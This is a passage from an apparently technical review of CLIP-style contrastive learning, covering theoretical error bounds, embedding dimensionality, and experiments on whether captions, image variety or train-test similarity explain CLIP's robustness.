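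They also assume that a good scoring function exists. With probability at least 1 − α, it must score matching pairs above mismatched ones by a margin γ, and its scores for pairs with the same feature must have a variance of at most β. If the trained model's loss is within ε of this function's loss, then the probability that the right prompt is missing from the r highest-scoring prompts is at most ε′ / log(1 + r), where

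$$\varepsilon'=(C_B+2)\left[\varepsilon+\frac{C M B\,\alpha}{\tau}+\frac{C(\beta M B)^{1/3}}{\tau}+2B\,e^{-\gamma/\tau}\right]$$

Here B is the batch size, M limits the size of the model's raw similarity scores, C is a constant apart from logarithmic factors, and C_B shrinks as batches grow.

The logarithm comes from the form of the loss. For one image, the loss over the K prompts is the logarithm of a sum in which the right prompt contributes 1 and each wrong prompt contributes e raised to the power (its score − the right prompt's score)/τ. If r wrong prompts score at least as high as the right one, each contributes at least 1, so the loss is at least log(1 + r). A model with a low average loss therefore can't often score wrong prompts at least as high as the right one.

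The independence assumption is hard to satisfy. If the shared feature is just "dog", a photo of a brown dog captioned "brown dog" violates it, because the colour also links the image to the text. Including colour in the feature solves this, but then the classes are no longer simply dogs and cats.

With realistic numbers, the bound is too loose to be informative about CLIP. Take CLIP's batch size of 32,768, a temperature of 0.01 and the margin of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration. Even with perfect training and perfect separation, so that ε, α and β are all zero, the last term in the brackets is 2.98. The bound on the top-1 error is then at least 8.6, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A margin of 0.2 would make this term negligible, but α would still have to be tiny. If C and M are about 1, the bound becomes useless once the good scoring function fails to separate the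 pairs in more than about one in ten million comparisons, and web captions are surely too noisy to meet that standard. Mehta and Harchaoui also object that the bound increases with the batch size and doesn't explicitly depend on prompt quality.

Chen and colleagues use the same framework to argue that the contrastive loss matters. They compare it with a simpler method that trains the image encoder to predict the text's vector with the smallest squared error. The resulting embedding preserves the shared feature, so a linear probe can recover it. But the embedding also contains the average of whatever else texts about that feature include, which can distort comparisons with a particular prompt. In a constructed case with K classes, the simpler method's zero-shot error is at least 1/(3K) however much data there is, whereas the contrastive model's error can become arbitrarily small. This difference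 may be tiny, since 1/(3K) is only about 0.03% with 1,000 classes.

Their experiment shows a much larger difference, but probably for another reason. They trained models on about three million captioned images, and the contrastive model scored 63.9% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of small images. A model trained only to bring the embeddings of true pairs together scored 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. It also did badly with linear probes, even though the theory predicts that a squared-error model should do well with them. This model probably collapsed, because with nothing pushing mismatched pairs apart, two trainable encoders can minimise the loss by giving every image and text the same vector. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using negatives than for the theorem.

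Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, ask how much information the embeddings retain. In statistics, a summary of some data is sufficient for a quantity if it keeps everything the data reveals about that quantity. Oko and colleagues show that encoders whose contrastive loss is close to the minimum are approximately sufficient, so the image embedding keeps nearly everything the image reveals about its text. Lin and Mei express the shortfall as a loss of mutual information:

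$$\mathrm{Suff}(T)=I(X;Y)-I(T(X);Y)$$

Here X is the image, Y now stands for the text, and T(X) is the image's embedding. In the dog-and-cat example, an encoder with no shortfall must distinguish dog images from cat images but can treat all dog images as identical. The result helps explain why one model can serve many tasks, since a good embedding keeps whatever information relevant to a task the captions carry.

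To show how much data this takes, Oko and colleagues also assume a specific hierarchical model of how images and texts are generated together. Transformers can efficiently approximate the functions this model requires by imitating belief propagation, an algorithm that combines uncertain evidence by passing messages between linked variables. Oko and colleagues' simulations support the theory. Mehta and Harchaoui point out that the analysis assumes ideal prompts and test data, which amounts to setting prompt bias and residual dependence to zero.

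More data can't remove every error. Lin and Mei's bound for SimCLR has one part that shrinks with the square root of the number of training pairs and another that depends on how well the chosen type of encoder can represent the ideal score. The second part remains even with unlimited data. Mehta and Harchaoui's bound for methods that estimate the density ratio has one part that shrinks with more training pairs, another that shrinks with more prompts, and a third that measures how far the overall mix of prompts differs from the training captions. Adding pairs or prompts doesn't remove the third part. Mehta and Harchaoui derived their rates for kernel methods, which are mathematically simpler than neural networks.

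None of these results can predict that CLIP will score 76% on ImageNet rather than 40% or 90%. Lin and Mei's bound contains a factor that grows with the range of the exponentiated scores. At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP's scores can range from −100 to 100, so the bound for CLIP would contain powers of e^100, which is about 10^43. Mehta and Harchaoui's bound has an unspecified constant, and calculating the residual dependence requires knowing the joint distribution of images, captions and labels, which is possible in a simulation but not for the web. The theory is more useful for identifying what accuracy depends on, and researchers can test some of these dependences directly, as they did in the experiment with real captions.

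### How many dimensions the embeddings need

The derivation assumed that the encoders could produce any table of scores. But each score is the dot product of two d-dimensional vectors, one computed from the image and one from the text, so the table of scores has a rank of at most d. The table of log density ratios may have a much higher rank.

Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that this is the only fundamental restriction on what CLIP's design can represent. Two separate encoders whose outputs are combined only in a final dot product can approximate practically any joint distribution of images and texts as closely as desired, if d is large enough. If the embeddings have length one, the temperature must also be adjustable.

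The required number of dimensions can be surprisingly high. Stuart and Wolf give an example in which the "image" x and the "text" y are each a single number between −1 and 1, and the log density ratio, up to a constant, is

$$\cos(\pi(x-y))+\cos(2\pi(x-y))$$

Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the function cos π(x − y) + cos 2π(x − y) is a sum of four products. The four-dimensional embedding (cos πx, sin πx, cos 2πx, sin 2πx)/√2, with the same formula for y and a temperature of 1/2, reproduces it exactly. Each embedding needs all four dimensions, even though the image and text contain only two numbers in total. With fewer dimensions, the error can't fall below a fixed positive amount, however large the encoders or the training set.

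A model with too few dimensions has to leave some information out. Mehta and Harchaoui show that the density ratio itself can be written as a sum of such products, ordered from the strongest link between images and texts to the weakest. Keeping the first d products gives the best approximation in squared error and drops the weakest links. CLIP's loss fits the logarithm of the ratio and weights errors differently, so this is only a rough guide to what CLIP would lose.

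Picking the right class takes far fewer dimensions than reproducing the ratios. If 1,000 class prompts are spaced evenly around a circle and each image is placed exactly at its prompt, every image is closest to the right prompt in just two dimensions. But neighbouring prompts have a cosine of 0.99998, so even at a temperature of 0.01 the right class is only about 0.2% more probable than the one next to it. A tiny error in an embedding could change the answer, and the training loss would remain high. More dimensions allow larger gaps between classes and let an image be close to several unrelated texts at once. Stuart and Wolf leave open how many dimensions a given accuracy requires.

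### Encoders with the same loss but different accuracy

The most serious objection to explanations based on the loss is that two encoders can have the same loss but differ completely in how useful they are. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, using a small artificial problem without any text. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and its label depends only on the first few values. A training pair is two copies of the same input, each with the first few values unchanged and the rest multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. This should teach the encoder to ignore the irrelevant values.

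Saunshi and colleagues then tested how well a linear classifier could predict the label from various encoders' embeddings:

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Shrinking a value doesn't change its sign, so the useless encoder can recover the original input from either copy and assign it an arbitrary code. The two copies then match perfectly and different inputs are far apart, which is all the loss measures, but inputs with the same label get unrelated codes. A linear encoder can't produce arbitrary codes, and it has the worst loss in the table but almost perfect accuracy. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, raised the neural network's accuracy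 by 15 points but barely changed its loss.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the altered copies of different inputs never overlap, any guarantee that ignores the type of encoder is vacuous. More data would not help, because the problem concerns the loss over the whole distribution, not just a limited sample. A useful guarantee must therefore account for inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

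The objection applies only partly to CLIP. If a CLIP model reached the exact minimum derived above, its scores would be fixed, up to a constant, for every image and text that can occur in the training data, so two such models would give the same zero-shot answers to any prompt that occurs there. Shared captions rule out arbitrary codes, because if "dog" accompanies many different dog photos, all of those photos must score highly with "dog".

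Real captions, however, are often sentences that occur only once. Two dog photos captioned "Rex at the lake" and "our new puppy" have no text in common, so a network could in principle memorise each pair and still achieve a low training loss. The encoders place the two photos close together only if they treat similar sentences and similar images alike. That tendency comes from the networks and how they are trained, not from the loss formula. Saunshi and colleagues also conclude that the network matters, but for a different reason than the limited sample considered here.

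The loss is also an average over pairs, so rare concepts have very little effect on it. If a concept appears in one of every 10,000 pairs and the model's loss on those pairs is higher by 5, the overall loss rises by only 0.0005. Two models with almost identical losses could therefore differ greatly on a test of rare species.

*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that as the contrastive loss approaches its optimum, the model's ability to rank relevant items above irrelevant ones approaches the best possible, and it quantifies how the two are related. This supports using the loss to train models for retrieval. But a model that ranks well on average may still classify poorly on some new tasks, particularly those whose images or prompts are rare in the training data.

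In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) include the network's architecture in their theory. Data can usually be grouped in many ways, for example by object, colour or background. They show that an encoder with limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This also explains how embeddings can work with far fewer dimensions than the data has groups, which earlier theories had trouble accounting for. Their evidence comes from contrastive learning on images and artificial data, so it doesn't establish which groupings CLIP's encoders favour.

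Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) strengthen the objection in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. They assume that hidden factors generate each example and ask when training recovers the distances between examples in terms of those factors. They prove that it does under an idealised form of sampling in which an example's partner can come from anywhere in the hidden space, with nearby partners more likely. If some factors never vary between partners, an encoder that distorts the distances can achieve a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. A corrected loss puts the distance-preserving encoders among the best solutions, but other encoders can do equally well, so recovering the distances still depends on the architecture. Consistent with this account, architecture mattered more in their CIFAR-10 experiments when the pairs were less varied. They did not test image-text pairs, where the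 captions determine which factors vary between partners.

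## Captions against labels on the same images

The theory describes what a model could learn from captions, but CLIP's training images also differed from those of earlier classifiers. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, researchers have trained models on the same images, some with captions and some with class labels or no text at all. The best-known of these experiments found that captions made no difference to robustness. Later ones found that captions had some benefits, mostly for other abilities.

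### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

Fang and colleagues asked which of five differences between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers caused CLIP's high effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. The differences were the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

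Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images as the cause of effective robustness. They found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The contrastive loss also seems unlikely to be the cause, because image-only contrastive methods such as SimCLRv2 had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues tested the prompts by running a trained CLIP model with over a hundred combinations of class names and templates, some of which surrounded the class name with random words. Certain prompts increased effective robustness, but only because they made the model less accurate.

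A model's effective robustness can rise even when its accuracy falls on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. OpenAI's model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, which is 5.7 points above the ImageNetV2 accuracy predicted by a line fitted to ordinary classifiers. If it guessed at random on a quarter of the images, its scores would fall to about 57.2% and 52.6%. But the line predicts only 43.3% on ImageNetV2 for a model that weak, so its effective robustness would rise to 9.3 points. Fang and colleagues found that changing the prompts had much the same effect as mixing in random guesses. It is therefore safest to compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

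### ImageNet photos with their original text

To test how language affects training, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and real captions. Many ImageNet photos came from Flickr, so the team used the old image addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of the 1.2 million training photos. They called the result ImageNet-Captions. One photo labelled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck", and a photo of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The text for 94% of the photos includes the class name, most often in the tags.

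Several models with the same ResNet-50 image encoder were trained on these photos. One learned to match the photos with their Flickr text using CLIP's contrastive loss, and another learned to predict the ImageNet labels. A third used the contrastive loss with template sentences like "a photo of a drake" in place of the Flickr text.

The model trained on Flickr text reached 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for labels and 50.5% for templates. The contrastive loss therefore wasn't the reason for the Flickr model's low score. Putting a template in front of the full Flickr text gave only 34.7%, which suggests that the additional words made the classes harder to learn. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure anything else the model may have learned from those words.

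For a fair comparison of robustness, the table includes label-trained models that used only part of the photos and so had ImageNet accuracy close to that of the caption model:

| Training text and share of photos | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr text, 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
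| Labels, 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Templates, 100% | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Labels, 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

The caption model scores between the two smaller label models on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet, so it has no consistent advantage over them. The template model beats the full label model on ImageNet but does worse on all four shifted sets. The contrastive and label models used different optimisers and numbers of training passes, so these smaller differences may have nothing to do with the text.

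Fang and colleagues also replaced the new text encoder with one that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Keeping this encoder fixed raised ImageNet accuracy to 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness.

However, ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photos, so a model couldn't learn from its captions what a sketch of a duck looks like. The experiment is strong evidence that captions don't compensate for a lack of varied images, but it doesn't show whether captions help a model make better use of varied images.

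### Labels taken from captions

The second experiment used a more varied set of about 15 million Flickr photos from YFCC, on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the photos alone with SimCLR. They then searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the photos that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network to predict that class, using no text encoder at either stage.

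The search labelled only 1.7 million photos, or 11% of the total. One class had 280,351 photos, another had one, and 47 classes, including tiger shark and French horn, had none. Because the classes were so uneven, sampling them equally during fine-tuning helped a lot, raising accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1% in an early version. The image-only stage mattered even more, since a network that skipped it reached only 5.7%.

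| Training on YFCC | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images only, then labels from text matches | 35.7% | 18.8% |

On the shifted sets, both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that the varied images are the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps indirectly because nobody has to label the images consistently. They did not establish which property of the images matters.

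The result shows that a model can be about as robust as CLIP without a text encoder. The captions still supplied its labels, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without language. The model can recognise only the ImageNet classes it was fine-tuned on. Adding a class would mean searching the captions again and retraining, whereas a CLIP user only has to write another prompt.

### Captions against images alone

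Captions could still make the image embeddings more useful for new tasks, even if they don't make the model more robust. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* tests this by comparing CLIP with SimCLR, using the same photos, image encoder and random image alterations for both. It scores each model by the average accuracy of linear probes on 12 classification datasets, not by zero-shot accuracy.

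The first comparison used about 120,000 photos from COCO, each with five captions written by paid annotators. An ordinary classifier trained on COCO's object labels averaged 47.2%, and CLIP averaged 57.5%. But SimCLR averaged 56.0% without any text, so most of CLIP's advantage over labels didn't depend on captions. Choosing one of the five captions at random in each training step raised CLIP's average to 61.3%.

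With web text, the result depended heavily on the captions. Conceptual Captions pairs web images with filtered alt text, while YFCC's titles are unfiltered. For the last column, BLIP's captioning model wrote new captions for the web images.

| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP, one original caption | CLIP, five descriptive captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | 61.3% (human) |
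| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 57.8% (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 58.8% (BLIP) |

On YFCC, training with the original titles produced far worse embeddings than training without text. Replacing each title with even one BLIP caption raised CLIP from 34.7% to 54.8%. The photos stayed the same, so the difference must come from the text. But BLIP was trained on a much larger set of image-text pairs, so its captions added information from outside the 100,000 photos.

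More data also made up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at roughly 200,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions and 500,000 from YFCC. When there are few pairs and their wording varies widely, the same word may rarely appear twice.

The researchers also generated captions from COCO's object labels. When these were complete and consistent, they worked slightly better than one human caption per photo, but with five captions per photo, the human ones worked about two points better. People evidently mention useful things that the labels leave out, but the model needs several descriptions of the same photo to benefit.

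Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, ran a larger comparison using 10 million web images, training one model with CLIP's loss and another with DINO, an image-only method. Linear probes on the two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and ImageNetV2 (53.0% and 53.5%), which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding about robustness.

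The differences appeared on narrower classes. CLIP scored 74.7% on car models against DINO's 54.1%, and 52.3% on bird species against DINO's 43.0%. Two similar cars may differ only in small details, but their captions often give different model names, so training pushes CLIP to separate them. This advantage doesn't hold for every fine-grained task, since DINO was two points better on flowers. CLIP's embeddings were also better for reading text in images. When Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, the version with CLIP answered 47.5% of questions about such text correctly, compared with 40.0% for DINO.

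### How detailed captions could improve robustness

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) disputes the claim that varied images alone explain CLIP's robustness. It describes two ways detailed captions could help.

Training on captions can require a model to learn differences within a class. Suppose that nearly all training photos of cows show them on grass, and nearly all photos of camels show them on sand. A classifier trained on labels needs only to separate cows from camels, and the background is the easier clue because grass varies much less than cows do. A contrastive model must also match each cow photo with its own caption rather than another cow's. If the captions describe the animals, the model has to learn what cows look like.

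In their mathematical version, each photo has one number for the animal and one for the background. The animal number averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance σ². The background number is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the background matches the animal with probability p. For linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, the similarity between a photo and the prompt for class y (+1 for cow, −1 for camel) is approximately

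$$y\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{animal}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}\right]$$

The σ² appears because the captions describe how individual animals differ, which strengthens the link between the animal in the photo and the animal in the text. When σ = 1 and p is close to 1, the animal counts twice as much as the background.

Xue and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the contrastive model classifies at least 81% of images correctly when animals and backgrounds are combined at random. No model could exceed 85%, and a classifier trained on labels gets at most 67%. For animals on the wrong background, such as a cow on sand, the contrastive model gets about 69% right and the label classifier at most 33%. If the captions name the animal and background without describing them, the σ² disappears. The animal and background then count equally, and accuracy for cows on sand falls to about 50%.

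Captions can also help a model learn about one class from pictures of another. Most photos of trees show green leaves, so a label-trained classifier may rely on green to recognise trees. Bare trees appear in the background of photos of wolves and ski resorts, but the label "wolf" doesn't identify them as trees. A caption that mentions the bare tree helps the model learn that trees aren't always green.

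In the theory, each class has a genuine feature and a misleading one, and weaker versions of both appear independently in images of other classes. Suppose the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the genuine one, and features have a third of their usual strength when they appear in images of other classes. A label classifier then gets at most 60% accuracy once the misleading features stop matching the classes. The contrastive model can reach 100%, but the theorem's condition requires more than 3,584 classes. Each background object, such as a tree, contributes very little, so the captions must cover many subjects. If they mention only the main object, they carry the same information as labels and the contrastive model loses its advantage.

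The evidence from real images is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness than label-trained ones, and replacing the captions with labels reduced it. But the contrastive models had lower accuracy on unshifted images, so the two kinds of model did about equally well on the shifted ones. A separate test with encoders trained from scratch supports the first mechanism more directly, because robustness fell when the loss no longer pushed apart images and texts of the same class.

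The theory is compatible with the ImageNet-Captions results. Flickr titles and tags seldom describe an object's appearance, and template sentences contain no more information than labels, so neither should help much. The theory may also explain why fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels failed to improve CLIP on shifted images, since the fitted classifier can again rely on backgrounds and other misleading clues.

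Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models and label classifiers on the same mixtures of photos, paintings, sketches and other styles. More varied styles helped both, but CLIP did better at every level of variety. ImageNet-Captions couldn't provide this comparison, in which the images were varied and the models still differed. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the richer captions explain the difference, but they did not test this separately. Only the photos had real captions. The other images had template captions, some of which named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", and so gave CLIP information that the classifier's labels lacked.

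Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, offer some indirect support for the cow-and-grass argument. They trained two copies of an image encoder on bird photos, one to predict the species and the other to help generate captions, and then fine-tuned both to classify species. Training on captions did not improve accuracy. But maps of which image regions influenced each encoder showed that beaks, wings and other annotated parts mattered more to the caption-trained one, and the background mattered less. The captions described the birds and deliberately left out the background, which favoured this result more than most captions would. The experiment also used caption generation instead of contrastive training.

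### Web-scale training without captions

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* concludes that captions can be worth more than any number of additional images, because SimCLR improved little with more data. The paper's largest training sets contained two million images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025) repeated the comparison with two billion images. They trained CLIP on image-text pairs from the MetaCLIP collection and DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on the images alone. The models had one to seven billion parameters.

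They tested the encoders mainly on visual question answering. They connected each frozen image encoder to the same language model, trained the combined system on images with questions and answers, and measured its accuracy on 16 tests. At two billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0% and the image-only model 50.8%. CLIP stopped improving at about three billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it at five billion.

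After training on eight billion images, counting repeats, the largest image-only model averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.8% for the largest published MetaCLIP model. Linear probes on ImageNet gave 86.5% for the image-only model and 86.4% for MetaCLIP. Image-only training can therefore match training on captions, at least on these tasks, despite the advantage captions had in the smaller experiments.

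CLIP's lead at two billion parameters came mostly from questions about charts, documents and other images containing text, where it scored 36.1% to the image-only model's 26.8%. Fan and colleagues then trained the image-only model on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score on these questions rose to 40.4%, and its overall average passed CLIP's. Selecting suitable training images could therefore replace captions for teaching a model to read text in images.

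Training on web images also gave better results than training on ImageNet when models saw no captions. An image-only model with three billion parameters averaged 51.7% after training on the web images and 46.4% after training on ImageNet, and making the ImageNet-trained models larger didn't help. The web collection was more varied but also far larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

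Language still played a part in these experiments, because Xu and colleagues had selected the MetaCLIP images by their texts, and the question-answering systems learned to connect images with words after the image encoder was trained. Fan and colleagues showed that the encoder can learn without captions, but we can't tell from their results how well it would learn from images that nobody had selected by their text.

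### What captions contribute

Captions seem to improve robustness mainly by making it practical to gather and use varied images. The ImageNet-Captions and YFCC experiments support this, as does the similar accuracy of CLIP and DINO on ImageNetV2. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that captions have some further effect when the images are varied. None of these experiments compares captions with labels on hundreds of millions of images, so the size of that effect in a model like OpenAI's is unknown.

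Varied data also matters for zero-shot classification itself. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) adds several training objectives to the contrastive loss, including answering questions about images. These improve retrieval of matching images and texts, but the paper concludes that richer supervision alone cannot make up for the limited range of concepts in smaller datasets.

Captions also help train an image encoder, mainly to recognise the things they mention. They help it distinguish car models and bird species, whose names differ more clearly than their appearance. For broader abilities, much of the advantage over image-only training disappears when the image-only models are larger and trained on more images. Poor captions can make the encoder worse when there are few of them.

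The most distinctive role of captions is to connect images with words, which lets a user define a new task by typing class names. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their image-only models can't do zero-shot classification as they stand. But zero-shot classification doesn't require training the image encoder on captions. One could freeze an image-only encoder and train a text encoder to match it, as Tschannen and colleagues did with captioning models. This still requires paired text, but only after the image encoder is trained.

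Recent image-only models learn some of this connection from words that appear in pictures. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names on background photos and compared their embeddings, after correcting for the background. In the two largest DINOv3 models, the ten words nearest a country's name included its capital for 60% of countries, compared with 55% in a small CLIP model. The CLIP model was better at synonyms, finding 20% of them, while the DINOv3 models found 6% and 10%. Fan and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model found no capitals, so training on web images doesn't guarantee the effect.

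Gjølbye and colleagues also found that the embedding of a printed class name, such as "tiger", points in a similar direction to the average embedding of photos of that class. A printed word might therefore serve as a crude prompt without any paired captions. Their test averaged each word over 96 backgrounds and each class over about 50 photos, and matching these averages is much easier than classifying a single photo.

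## Removing test-like images from the training data

CLIP might be robust to changes in image style simply because its training images are varied. The web is full of sketches, paintings and cartoons, so a model trained on it has already seen many drawings before it is tested on a drawing of a dog.

Two studies tested this explanation by removing images from a web dataset and retraining CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the images most similar to the test images, and accuracy stayed high. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed nearly all renditions, and accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The 2024 paper, co-written by all five researchers from the 2023 study, disputes the earlier conclusion.

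### Copies of test images

Both experiments started from LAION-400M. Removing images that closely repeated others in the collection left about 200 million, a set the researchers call LAION-200M. Training on this smaller set barely lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 62.9% to 62.1%.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also counted near-duplicates of test images. Of the 50,889 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 (3.1%) had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and 18 had one in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's ordinary test photos, they found 1,336 near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set but only 70 in LAION-400M. They found none for ObjectNet in either training set. Even if CLIP recognised those 1,553 sketches only because it had trained on copies, they would account for just three percentage points of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch.

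The true number of copies may be lower, because the count relied on the distance between embeddings. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that such a test can flag scans of different patients because they show the same view. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), a manual check confirmed only 15 overlapping images among 1,195 candidate pairs. Removing those 15 from the 25,417 test images changed average retrieval accuracy by at most 0.02 points.

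*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's CLIP paper, also found that duplicates had very little effect. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) objects that this analysis assumes the duplicated images are otherwise typical of the test set. It searches YFCC100M, which overlaps with CLIP's training data, and concludes that similar training images do help on shifted test sets. Similar images are far more common than copies, so they could have a much larger effect.

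### Removing the closest matches

To measure similarity, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran all the images through a separate CLIP encoder that was already trained. The similarity of two images is the cosine between their embeddings, which reflects both what they show and their style. For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

$$s(t,D)=\max_{x\in D}\cos(v(t),v(x))$$

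where v is the encoder. CLIP was more accurate on test images that had closer neighbours in its training data. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when the similarity was about 0.38, and up to 69% when it was close to 1.

This correlation doesn't prove that the neighbours cause the correct answers. A clear drawing of a common animal may be easy to recognise and also resemble many drawings on the web. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they fine-tuned models on some visual styles and tested them on another (*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, 2024). Accuracy depended far more on how close the original model had placed each test image to the text for its correct class. This similarity predicts accuracy better but hardly explains it, since zero-shot classification uses the same similarity to choose its answer.

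Removing images and retraining gives more direct evidence. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most similar to a test set, accuracy on that test set fell much faster than when they removed images at random. Removing the least similar images reduced accuracy almost not at all. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to six ImageNet test sets averaged 50.7% accuracy on them, the same as a model trained on all 200 million. Removing the images close to ImageNet sometimes improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers, so those images weren't better training data for every purpose.

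These removals were too large to isolate the effect of very close matches. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore made LAION no more similar to each test image than ImageNet's training set is. They removed every LAION image x for which

$$\cos(v(t),v(x)) > s(t,\text{ImageNet})$$

for at least one test image t. Suppose the closest ImageNet photo to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60. A LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.80 must go, while one with 0.55 can stay unless it is too close to another test image. The researchers also added ImageNet's training photos to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so that the nearest-neighbour similarities would match. This brought the total to about 201 million images.

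About 97% of the test sketches had a closer match in LAION-200M than in ImageNet, but only 15% of ImageNet's ordinary test photos did. Pruning for sketches therefore removed far more images than pruning for photos:

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M plus ImageNet | None | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 43.99% |
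| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.75% | 50.14% | 72.82% | 43.73% |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

Removing the 8.3 million training images that most closely matched the test images, about 4% of the data, lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.78%. The line fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's lead over that prediction was about 36 points before the removal, so the removed images explain roughly 15% of it.

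The 14% baseline is questionable. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that ImageNet accuracy alone can't give a fair prediction for models trained on other data. When they based the prediction on several test sets that together covered the models' training data, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. CLIP still does better when accuracy on sketches is compared directly. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.21% on ImageNet but only 27.58% on sketches, 17 points below the pruned CLIP model.

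A bigger problem is that the pruning matched only the distance to the nearest training image, not the number of images at about that distance. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was at least 90% of the cut-off, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers expected this large group to strongly influence accuracy. They acknowledged that they had not removed sketches as a style, partly because it is hard to say whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photo, counts as a sketch.

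### Removing the renditions

For the 2024 experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues classified such cases by texture. They labelled an image a photograph if it kept its fine texture, even if it was blurry or had a watermark, and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They labelled an image ambiguous if it mixed the two, like a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, or if it consisted mainly of text.

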